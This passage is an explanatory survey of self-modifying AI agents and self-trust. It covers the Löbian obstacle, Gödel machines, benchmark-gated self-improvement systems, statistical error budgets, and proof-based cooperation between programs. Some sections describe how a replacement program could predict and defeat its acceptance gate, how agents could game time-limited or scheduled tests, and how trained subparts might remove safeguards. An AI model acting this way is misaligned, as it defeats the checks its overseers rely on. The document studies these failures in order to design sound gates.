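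The first version must still assume t nested cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar show how to justify this by adding to ZFC the much stronger assumption that a Mahlo cardinal exists. Set theorists often work with that assumption, but ZFC cannot prove it, and the safety of a file would depend on it. The software worked, but they left its use on an actual self-modifying system to future work.

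### Why the work largely stopped

By 2026 researchers mostly cited the Löbian obstacle without working on it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) covers tiling and Vingean reflection in one sentence of its survey of related work, citing work from 2013 and 2015. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so it does not need a solution to the obstacle.

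Part of the explanation is technical. Demski and Garrabrant reported in 2019 that the positive results were limited to satisficers, agents that accept any action meeting a fixed standard. A satisficer can trust its successor if it can prove that every action the successor takes will meet the standard. An agent that wants the best available result has to compare the successor's unknown choices with the alternatives, and a proof that those choices are good enough does not show which is better. People interested in tiling had tried an intermediate design that improves on a fallback plan where it can, but this had its own problems.

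Abram Demski later lost interest in the proof-based approach for related reasons. In late 2024 he wrote that results based on probability seemed strong enough and that their solutions looked "much less suspicious". He also thought an agent was better described as maximizing expected value than as proving every action safe. He preferred to prove safety properties of the system as a whole and to check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong.

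In slides from a talk, Ramana Kumar (2017), who built the HOL software with Fallenstein, called proofs about AI "premature" because nobody could yet say clearly what an AI system should do. Kumar made an exception for reflective reasoning, where formal methods could help at once. Proof-based tiling could therefore proceed without a specification of good behaviour, but an agent that used it would still need one.

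The institutional changes began with MIRI's move towards machine learning in 2016, the year logical induction offered another route to self-trust. Its agent foundations team lasted until the institute turned to outreach and policy to try to halt the most advanced AI development. MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that MIRI eliminated the team when it changed strategy. By August he still had no funding, after spending much of his research time that year on the decision and on looking for grants and jobs.

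The closure hurt what remained of tiling research, including the probabilistic kind, but researchers had already stopped working on the proof-based constructions. When Demski advertised for collaborators a few months later, he knew of nobody else from the earlier period who was still working on tiling. He blamed this partly on people expecting powerful AI to arrive soon. Tiling results were still very theoretical, which gave those people reason to work on something else.

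### Payor's small tiling result

In May 2025, *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) presented a new proof-based result about a program that must answer two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every program in any chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

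The natural first attempt is to call a program good if it takes the chocolate and so does every later program in any chain of successors. The bot accepts a successor Y if it finds a proof that Y is good. To accept a copy of itself, it must prove that it accepts only good successors, which means proving □good(Y) → good(Y) for every Y. The Löbian obstacle applies because some of those programs refuse the chocolate and are therefore not good.

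Payor changes the definition. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in this same sense. The bot again accepts Y when it finds a proof that Y is good. To accept its own copy, it must prove:

□good(Y) → □good(Y), for every Y.

This is trivially true, so the bot accepts its copy. It also accepts the first bot and every successor that the first bot would have accepted.

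The bot proves that each later acceptance will come with a proof. Concluding that the later programs will take the chocolate also requires assuming that those proofs are correct. The bot cannot assume this in general, though its designers can, just as the designers of the valve's filter had to trust their own formal system. The theorem prover Milawa already uses a similar idea. As Fallenstein and Kumar describe, it lets users replace its whole proof checker if they first prove that the old checker could prove everything the new one can. That condition compares what the two checkers can prove and does not require either to prove that its own conclusions are true.

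The definition of "good" refers to itself. One commenter worried that there might be many versions of the definition, and that a bot would trust exact copies of itself but not bots built on another version. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the versions provably equivalent.

Small changes still defeat the method. Suppose another bot accepts Y when it finds a proof that a proof of Y's goodness *exists*. Payor's bot rejects this seemingly harmless bot because approving it would require □□good(Y) → □good(Y), which Löb's theorem also blocks. Payor calls the fix brittle and specific to the problem, and notes that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The fix worked because the successor also searches for proofs, which allowed an additional □.

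Another commenter asked whether very high probabilities would be enough. If the risk of failure is at most 0.5% in the first generation and halves in each one after that, the risk over the endless chain is at most 1%. Payor replied that an agent would first need a reason to trust those probabilities on questions of safety. He expected that logic could eventually do whatever probability could here, although some pieces were missing.

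### Tiling without proofs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes a probabilistic approach. Stuart Armstrong had earlier observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had not shown that agents that reason this way tile. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Instead of looking for safety proofs, the agents follow updateless decision theory, which chooses the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

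In the first result, an agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to solder its circuits and then act as if it had. Demski and colleagues assume the world is fair, in the sense that payoffs depend on the agent's behaviour and not on how the agent produces it. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

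They find this unsatisfying because the original problem was how an agent can trust a later decision that it cannot predict, and an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to. Their second result covers agents that choose one action at a time, but these agents can fail to coordinate with themselves. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2. It therefore presses red and may lock itself into the worse outcome, so it would gain by changing how it decides.

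The theorem therefore assumes that no such traps occur. Demski and colleagues admit that this is too strong, because the agent's trust in itself then depends on a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption about its own decisions. They then try narrower assumptions that would make the agent reason more realistically about its later choices, and present all the results as sketches.

A reader of Demski's call for collaborators suggested keeping the top level of reasoning fixed. The learning algorithm would stay the same while the AI it produced became very powerful, which might make useful properties easier to prove. Fallenstein and Kumar's simpler operating system similarly fixes its replacement mechanism, and *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* raises the possibility of restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. In both of these cases,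 the designers know which part is fixed and can check that it stays fixed.

Demski doubted that this would work for a system whose algorithm nobody understands. Training might produce parts of the system with goals of their own, including goals about how the system should change, and nobody would know how to rule this out. He thought that even designers who never meant to let a system modify itself should want safeguards that it would choose to keep. Otherwise, they would have to make sure it never got the chance to remove them.

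## Deciding whether a self-modifying agent may change itself

Some AI systems already rewrite parts of themselves. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code, and it can edit its own source files like any others. Suppose a coding agent can change a file only by rewriting the whole file, and it proposes adding a tool that lets it replace a single piece of text. If the tool works badly, the agent's later edits will be worse, including those to itself. The procedure that accepts or rejects such changes, called a gate, can require a proof that the tool will help, a good test score, or enough evidence to keep the risk of a mistake below a set level.

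### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that may rewrite its own code only if it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The machine starts with two programs: a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm and deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and the proofs they require. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever the designers know about its environment. They also state the goal, which is usually to maximise the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

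The searcher builds its proofs with a few fixed instructions. One adds an axiom to the current proof, and another applies a rule of inference. A third reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem, so observations can enter the proofs too. The searcher also stores a candidate rewrite, and after each attempt it checks whether it has proved the *target theorem*:

u(switch to the rewrite at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

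Here u is expected utility, and t is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the machine proves this, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

A machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the machine earns 1 point a minute, has 10,000 minutes left, and would need another 1,000 minutes to find a rewrite that earns 1.5 points a minute. If it keeps searching, it will earn 1,000 + 9,000 × 1.5 = 14,500 points. Switching now to a different rewrite that earns 1.1 points a minute but deletes the proof searcher would earn 11,000 points, so the target theorem is false for that rewrite. If the same rewrite left the searcher running, the machine would earn 1,100 + 13,500 = 14,600 points, and the theorem would be true.

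This is the basis of Schmidhuber's claim that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal". The machine never accepts a small gain that prevents a larger one later, because it must first prove that switching now is better than waiting. This optimality is relative to the axioms and the initial searcher, so the result need not be the best program possible. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's systems U(n), described above, are consistent but prove false sentences. A machine with such axioms could prove a false target theorem and make a harmful change.

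Some target theorems are easy to prove. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making it or of not making it. It is much harder to prove that a new editing tool will help a coding agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this depends on how the agent's language model was trained and on the tasks it meets, and that a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would need axioms about a large neural network and its future users, and nobody knows how to write them.

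Even when a proof exists, the search can take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries small programs that generate proofs and gives the shorter ones more time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10^20 of the total time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search may take about 10^23 steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. The searcher is still optimal up to a constant factor, because the factor of 10^20 stays the same however hard the problem is. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would have to find a proof first. If the new version will also act on proofs it has not yet found, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle as well.

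Schmidhuber acknowledged in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that nobody had built a practical Gödel machine. The later systems named after it all dropped the requirement for a proof.

### Accepting changes that pass a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues decided to try changes out and see what happened. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, which begins with a single simple one, and repeats these steps:

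1. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents attempt another 140.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

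The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks in which an agent must change existing code. After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent's score on a subset of the tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from changes to the code around it. One change was the editing tool in the example above. Others made the agent attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt.

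Two control runs tested which parts of the design mattered. In one, the original agent made every modification, so agents that became better at editing could not use that skill on their successors. Scores rose at first and then levelled off. The other run had no archive, and each agent modified the latest version that still worked, so one bad edit held back everything after it. Both runs did worse than the full system. A lenient gate helped because, twice in the best agent's ancestry, a child scored below its parent, and a gate that required an improvement every time would have ended that line.

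The best of 80 noisy scores is bound to be partly luck, but other tests suggest that much of the gain was real. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% and the original scored 14.2%. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the developed agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original scored 19.0%.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

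An agent that solves many tasks may still be poor at producing better agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.29, on 60 SWE-bench tasks, between the Darwin machine's scores and the success of an agent's best descendant. Their system pools an agent's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A passed 7 of 10 tests and its descendants 12 of 30, while agent B passed 5 of 10 and its descendants 24 of 30. The pooled rates are 19/40 for A and 29/40 for B, so the system is more likely to choose B as a parent. This kind of estimate had a correlation of 0.78.

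With the same starting agent and the same number of test attempts, the Huxley machine reached 56.7% on those 60 tasks and the Darwin machine 53.3%. The gap is only two tasks, so the Huxley machine's use of less than half the computing time is stronger evidence in its favour. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%.

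Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also prove that a system could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if it knew how good each agent's best descendant would be on average. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that proofs use no resources. The last assumption removes one of the main reasons nobody could build the original, and the Huxley machine only estimates the quantity that the theorem requires.

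Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, gave Huxley selection and a simple formula that predicts an edit's value before it is run the same number of test attempts. On Polyglot tasks not used in the search, Huxley selection raised GPT-4o's average score from 22.0% to 25.7%, and the formula raised it to 28.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 57.4% to 64.0% with Huxley selection and to 65.2% with the formula. These gains are much smaller than the Darwin machine's 30 points, though the starting agents and tasks were different.

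### Changing the editor and the judge

In the Darwin machine, an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at editing itself, because both tasks are programming. This doesn't hold if the benchmark task is reviewing scientific papers. *Hyperagents* (2026) addresses this by putting a task agent and a meta agent into one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can modify the whole program, including itself, so the system can change how it makes future changes.

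*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the test change as well. Its system develops coding agents alongside reviewing agents that judge the code. During each stage of the search, one frozen reviewer judges every coder. At the end of the stage, a new reviewer can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of patches that reviewers outside the system had already accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers cannot be compared.

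The resulting agent scored 82.1% on held-out tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, using GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. A system that combined Hyperagents with the Huxley search and kept a fixed judge scored 75.0%. At higher settings, the Red Queen agent reached 85.7%. The same method can work where no automatic test exists. For scientific papers, it raised the acceptance rate from 21.8% to 40.5%, but AI reviewers decided which papers to accept, so this is weaker evidence that the papers were better.

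*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own method of proving theorems, while the proof assistant Lean checks each proof. The checker stays fixed, but the practice tasks get harder as the agent improves. On 244 held-out problems, the agent's success rate rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, compared with 32.0% when the practice tasks stayed the same. The held-out score did not rise steadily, because the system chose agents by their results on the practice tasks. Lean can establish that a particular proof is correct, but whether a rewrite makes the agent better at finding proofs must still be estimated by testing it on a sample of problems.

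*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score in the family. Earlier systems usually based an edit on one failed attempt. This system can also compare an agent's attempts at different tasks to find a recurring weakness, or compare two agents' attempts at the same task to see what the better agent did.

| System | Tasks and language model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
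| Darwin (2025) | SWE-bench Verified subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley (2026) | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Red Queen (2026) | DeepSWE held-out tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low effort | 68.8% | 82.1% |
| Mendel (2026) | Polyglot, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The "before" figure for the Red Queen machine is the score of the same model running in a standard agent program. The scores can't be used to rank the four methods, because the models and tasks differ.

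### A budget for mistakes

None of these benchmark gates limits the chance of accepting a useless change by luck. Testing each change at the usual 5% significance level is not enough. If an agent proposes 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the chance that a system will ever accept a useless or harmful change to itself. The designers choose a total risk, such as 5%, and divide it among all the tests the system will ever run. Before each test, the system fixes the exact old and new versions and reserves part of this risk. It then compares the versions on fresh data and accepts the new one only if a useless change would have had no more than the reserved chance of doing so well. The probability that at least one of several events happens is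 never greater than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of ever accepting a useless or harmful change is at most the chosen total. The tests do not have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it.

The number of tests may be unlimited, so the allowances have to shrink quickly enough to add up to 5%. One rule gives test number t an allowance of 0.0304/t². These allowances add up to 5% because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is π²/6, or about 1.645, and 0.0304 × 1.645 is about 0.05. The first three tests get about 3.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%. The first ten use about 4.7%, which leaves about 0.3% for the rest.

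Rejected changes use up the budget too. If they did not, an agent could keep proposing useless changes, each with a 3% chance of passing, until one got through.

For example, suppose the agents with and without the editing tool attempt the same fresh tasks, and on exactly 12 of them one agent succeeds and the other fails. If the tool made no difference, each of these 12 results would be like a coin toss. The new agent would have a 1.9% chance of winning at least 10, a 0.32% chance of winning at least 11, and a 0.024% chance of winning all 12. Ten wins would therefore be enough on the system's first test but not on its second. Eleven would be enough on the third test. By the twelfth, even 12 wins out of 12 would not be enough.

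Detecting small improvements takes far more data. A formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple test implies that about 9,200 paired attempts are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the success rate by five percentage points, if it is the first change tested. If it is the hundredth, about 20,700 are enough. More efficient tests may need fewer, but the Darwin machine evaluated even its best agents on only 200 tasks. A system can get enough attempts by repeatedly drawing the same tasks at random, but the guarantee then covers only that set of tasks.

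In a simulation by Wu and colleagues, a program changed its own numerical settings over 40 rounds. When it accepted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. They also tried their method on a real image classifier, where it accepted one new version and rejected the next. This shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are far too few to check the 5% limit.

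The guarantee is much weaker than the Gödel machine's. It establishes that each accepted change probably raises a chosen score, but not that accepting the change was better than waiting for another. The agent also cannot change the code that runs the tests and tracks the error budget, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher and the Red Queen machine replaces its reviewers. Changing the tests under the error budget would require a separate argument that the new ones are valid.

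### Why no automatic gate accepts exactly the improvements

Brian Moser and colleagues prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that, for all programs, no gate can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and nothing else. 

They use a very simple score, which is 1 if a program eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a perfect gate exists, and the current program always outputs 0, so its score is 0. Someone now proposes a replacement that contains a description of its own code, which quining makes possible. The replacement runs the gate on the proposal to install it and then does the opposite of what the decision calls for:

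- If the gate accepts, the replacement outputs 0. It is no improvement, so the gate should have rejected it.
- If the gate rejects, the replacement outputs 1. It is an improvement, so the gate should have accepted it.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts or rejects the replacement. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as one program can score higher than another. An ordinary editing tool would not behave like this replacement, but an agent that learned to predict its reviewer could behave more like it.

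Moser and colleagues rule out several ways around the result. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals fails for a similar reason. A gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal also fails, because a program could work through all the gate's possible random choices and follow the majority, and that program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop an agent from building the troublesome replacement, but that replacement still exists. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults people.

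A gate that accepts only changes proved to be improvements in a sound formal system will never accept a worse one, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list every proposal the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give a program that lists every improvement. No such program can exist, because some improvements replace a program that runs forever, and no program can list all the programs that run forever.

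Time limits make a full guarantee possible again, though of a different kind. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal for T steps and find an improvement if there is one. The contrary replacement no longer works because it has to run the whole gate, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

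But the guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise this score while making the program worse. With ten tasks, the series goes like this:

- The first program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly to count. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10.
- The second solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the last. Its measured score is 1 and its true score is 9.
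- Each later program solves one more task quickly and fails one more. After five changes the measured score is 5, and so is the true score.

The gate accepts every change, even without any attempt at deception. An error budget would not help, because the measured score does rise each time. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but nobody yet knows how fast the scores under the shorter and longer limits could diverge if an agent adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

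### Keeping a self-modifying agent able to learn

The scores discussed so far measure how well an agent performs, but a change to the agent can also affect whether it can still learn reliably from its data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem with an agent that can change the set of prediction rules it chooses from.

In one example, the agent sorts numbers into two classes by checking whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and it may raise the polynomial's degree whenever doing so increases its utility. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels on d + 1 different points. With 20 examples, an agent that reaches degree 19 can fit even random labels perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next number correctly, even if each increase in degree looked like an improvement on the data.

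Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its general guarantee of learning if and only if all the rules it could ever reach, taken together, have limited capacity. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the agent will very probably do almost as well as the best rule available, whatever the source of the data. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. The limit is needed even though the agent in their model changes itself only after proving that the change raises its utility, because that utility may reflect only the data it has already seen.

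The proposed remedy is to accept a change only if it improves the agent's results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's capacity below a limit that depends on how much data it has. The first condition would rule out an editing tool that did not help, and the second would rule out a change that let the agent fit almost anything. The theory assumes that examples come independently from a fixed source, which is rarely true of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Its guarantees also cover every possible source of data, so an agent that exceeds the limit may still learn well from the data it encounters.

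## Writing programs that cooperate because each can prove the other will

In the impossibility proof by Moser and colleagues, a replacement program predicts the gate's decision and does the opposite. Programs can also use predictions of each other to cooperate. Game theorists usually study cooperation with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2. In the one-shot version, they meet only once, so neither can punish the other later.

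Some theorists have argued that rational players should cooperate anyway, because two rational players in the same position should make the same choice, and both cooperating is better for them than both defecting. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". He thought that players needed only to know that they had similar abilities, which is controversial. In an open-source game, the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing, so each can try to work out what the other will do instead of assuming that it is similar.

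### Cooperating only with exact copies

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. It uses quining to get a copy of its own code for the comparison. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz later noted that a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2 points, and if one player submits any other program, the CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1.

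This cooperation is easy to break. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives the example of adding comments to the code. Comments have no effect when the program runs, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect. A player could give CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance and make sure that every program on it cooperates in return.

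Running the other program to see what it does causes a different problem. If each program starts by running the other, neither ever finishes.

### FairBot

FairBot looks for a proof instead:

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

The results in this section apply to programs that can consider proofs of any length. Programs with a limit on proof length, such as DupocBot(k), need a separate analysis.

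If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) explains that both outcomes look consistent, since each might cooperate because it can prove that the other does, or defect because it cannot rule out that the other will defect.

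Löb's theorem settles whether two FairBots cooperate with each other. Suppose two people write FairBots separately, in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. From the code of the two programs, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can easily turn it into a proof of A and a proof of B, so PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
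3. Together, these give □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The programs cooperate rather than defect because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. A program with the opposite rule would defect only if it found a proof that its opponent defects, and by the same argument, two such programs would both defect.

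The valve controller ran into the Löbian obstacle because it needed □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b, and proving that an action is safe does not make it safe. FairBot needs this kind of implication for only one sentence, "both programs cooperate". A proof of that sentence makes it true, because each program is written to cooperate if it finds the proof. PA can prove the implication from the code, without assuming that its own proofs are correct in general. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski 2025) describes the technique as arranging for belief in a desirable outcome to bring it about.

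The FairBots do not need to use the same formal system. One could use PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA with the added axiom that it is inconsistent. PA alone proves that they cooperate, and each system contains PA. The people who submit a FairBot still have reason to care whether its system is sound. If an opponent cooperates if and only if PA contains a contradiction, the FairBot with the false axiom would prove that this opponent cooperates, and would cooperate with it. The opponent would defect, because PA is consistent.

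A pair of sound FairBots is also a program equilibrium. If a player replaces one of them with a program that defects, the remaining FairBot defects too and the player gets 1 point. If the replacement cooperates, the player gets at most 2 points, the same as with FairBot. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses Löb's theorem to derive this equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that FairBot also cooperates with a similar program that uses simulation instead of proof.

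### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting such an opponent by arguing that people do the equivalent all the time. Their deliberately silly example is someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. If the virus counts as a player, it cooperates by not mutating into something worse, and the person could cooperate in return by going out and infecting friends, but hardly anyone would feel obliged to.

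Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with a program X only if it finds two proofs:

- a proof in PA that X cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof in PA+1 that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It is weaker than PA(1), described above, which adds the assumption that everything PA proves is true.

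CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3 points. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it is unexploitable if PA is sound.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program must test how its opponent treats some other program in order to provably cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how its opponent acts towards it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. FairBot and CooperateBot then both provably cooperate with the program, so it must treat them alike.

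### Working out a match level by level

Barasz and colleagues give a mechanical way to find the result of any match between *modal agents*. These are programs whose choices depend only on what PA can prove about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave identically.

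To use the method, first write each program as a formula. Let X(Y) mean "X cooperates with Y", and let ⊥ stand for a false sentence such as 0 = 1. Then:

- DefectBot(X) ↔ ⊥
- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) and □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot))

Here ¬ means "not", so ¬□⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent. PrudentBot's formula includes ¬□⊥ because a proof in PA that starts from this premise amounts to a proof in PA+1.

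The next step is to work out whether each formula is true at level 0, then level 1, and so on. The only special rule is that □φ is true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Since a program's choice at one level depends only on lower levels, two programs can depend on each other without an endless loop.

There is nothing below level 0, so every boxed formula is true there, even □⊥. Level 0 represents an imaginary case in which PA proves everything. At level 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is still true, as if PA were consistent but proved that it was not. Each higher level removes another false theorem of this kind. PA proves none of them, so the real result of the match is the one that holds at all sufficiently high levels. Such a result always exists, because a boxed formula can change only once, from true to false, and a modal agent's formula contains finitely many boxes.

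| Whose choice | Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot's, against itself | p ↔ □p | C | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot's, against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot's, against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D | D |

When FairBot plays itself, it cooperates at each level if it cooperates at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels to check, so FairBot cooperates there, and therefore at every level after that.

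When PrudentBot plays CooperateBot, the requirement that CooperateBot cooperates is met at every level. The other requirement becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot. "If PA is consistent, then 0 = 1" means that PA is inconsistent, so this simplifies to □□⊥. It is still true at level 1, because □⊥ is true at level 0, but it is false at level 2, because □⊥ is false at level 1.

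The same method shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. Suppose it looked for a proof in PA that its opponent defects against DefectBot. According to the table, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if □⊥, so PrudentBot would cooperate with FairBot only if □¬□⊥. That formula is false from level 1 onwards, so the two programs would defect against each other. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates", and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules this out, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

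Using PA+1 for both of PrudentBot's tests would not work either. PrudentBot would then cooperate with DefectBot if PA+1 were inconsistent, so to prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency, which it can't do. PrudentBot would therefore fail its own DefectBot test and defect against its copy. The DefectBot test has to use a stronger system than the other test.

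Using PA+1 is enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with itself and FairBot, but not with every reasonable program. A reply to *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that *PA proves* that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with its copy. It also defects against DefectBot, where its formula is □□⊥, as in the table's last row, but to prove this, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program. A version of PrudentBot that used PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, would cooperate. Demski regards this kind of sensitivity as a serious weakness. If an agent is confident that two formal systems are both sound, it should hardly matter which one it uses, but here the choice can decide whether two programs cooperate.

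### Why no program does best against everyone

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, so Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that does at least as well as any other against every opponent. No such program exists, because one possible opponent is TrollBot, which cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. A program must defect against DefectBot to do as well as possible against it, and TrollBot will then defect against that program. For example, PrudentBot gets 1 point against each of them, while CooperateBot gets 0 against DefectBot and 2 against TrollBot.

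TrollBot is only one example. Whenever two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other.

Even without programs like TrollBot, which Barasz and colleagues did not expect to arise naturally, some less spiteful opponents make it hard to find a program that does best against all the others. WaitFairBot is a slower FairBot whose formula makes it defect at every level up to some number K. Up to that level, no modal agent can distinguish it from DefectBot. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will have settled on defection before the wait is over. WaitFairBot then has no proof of cooperation to find, so both programs defect, although they might otherwise have cooperated.

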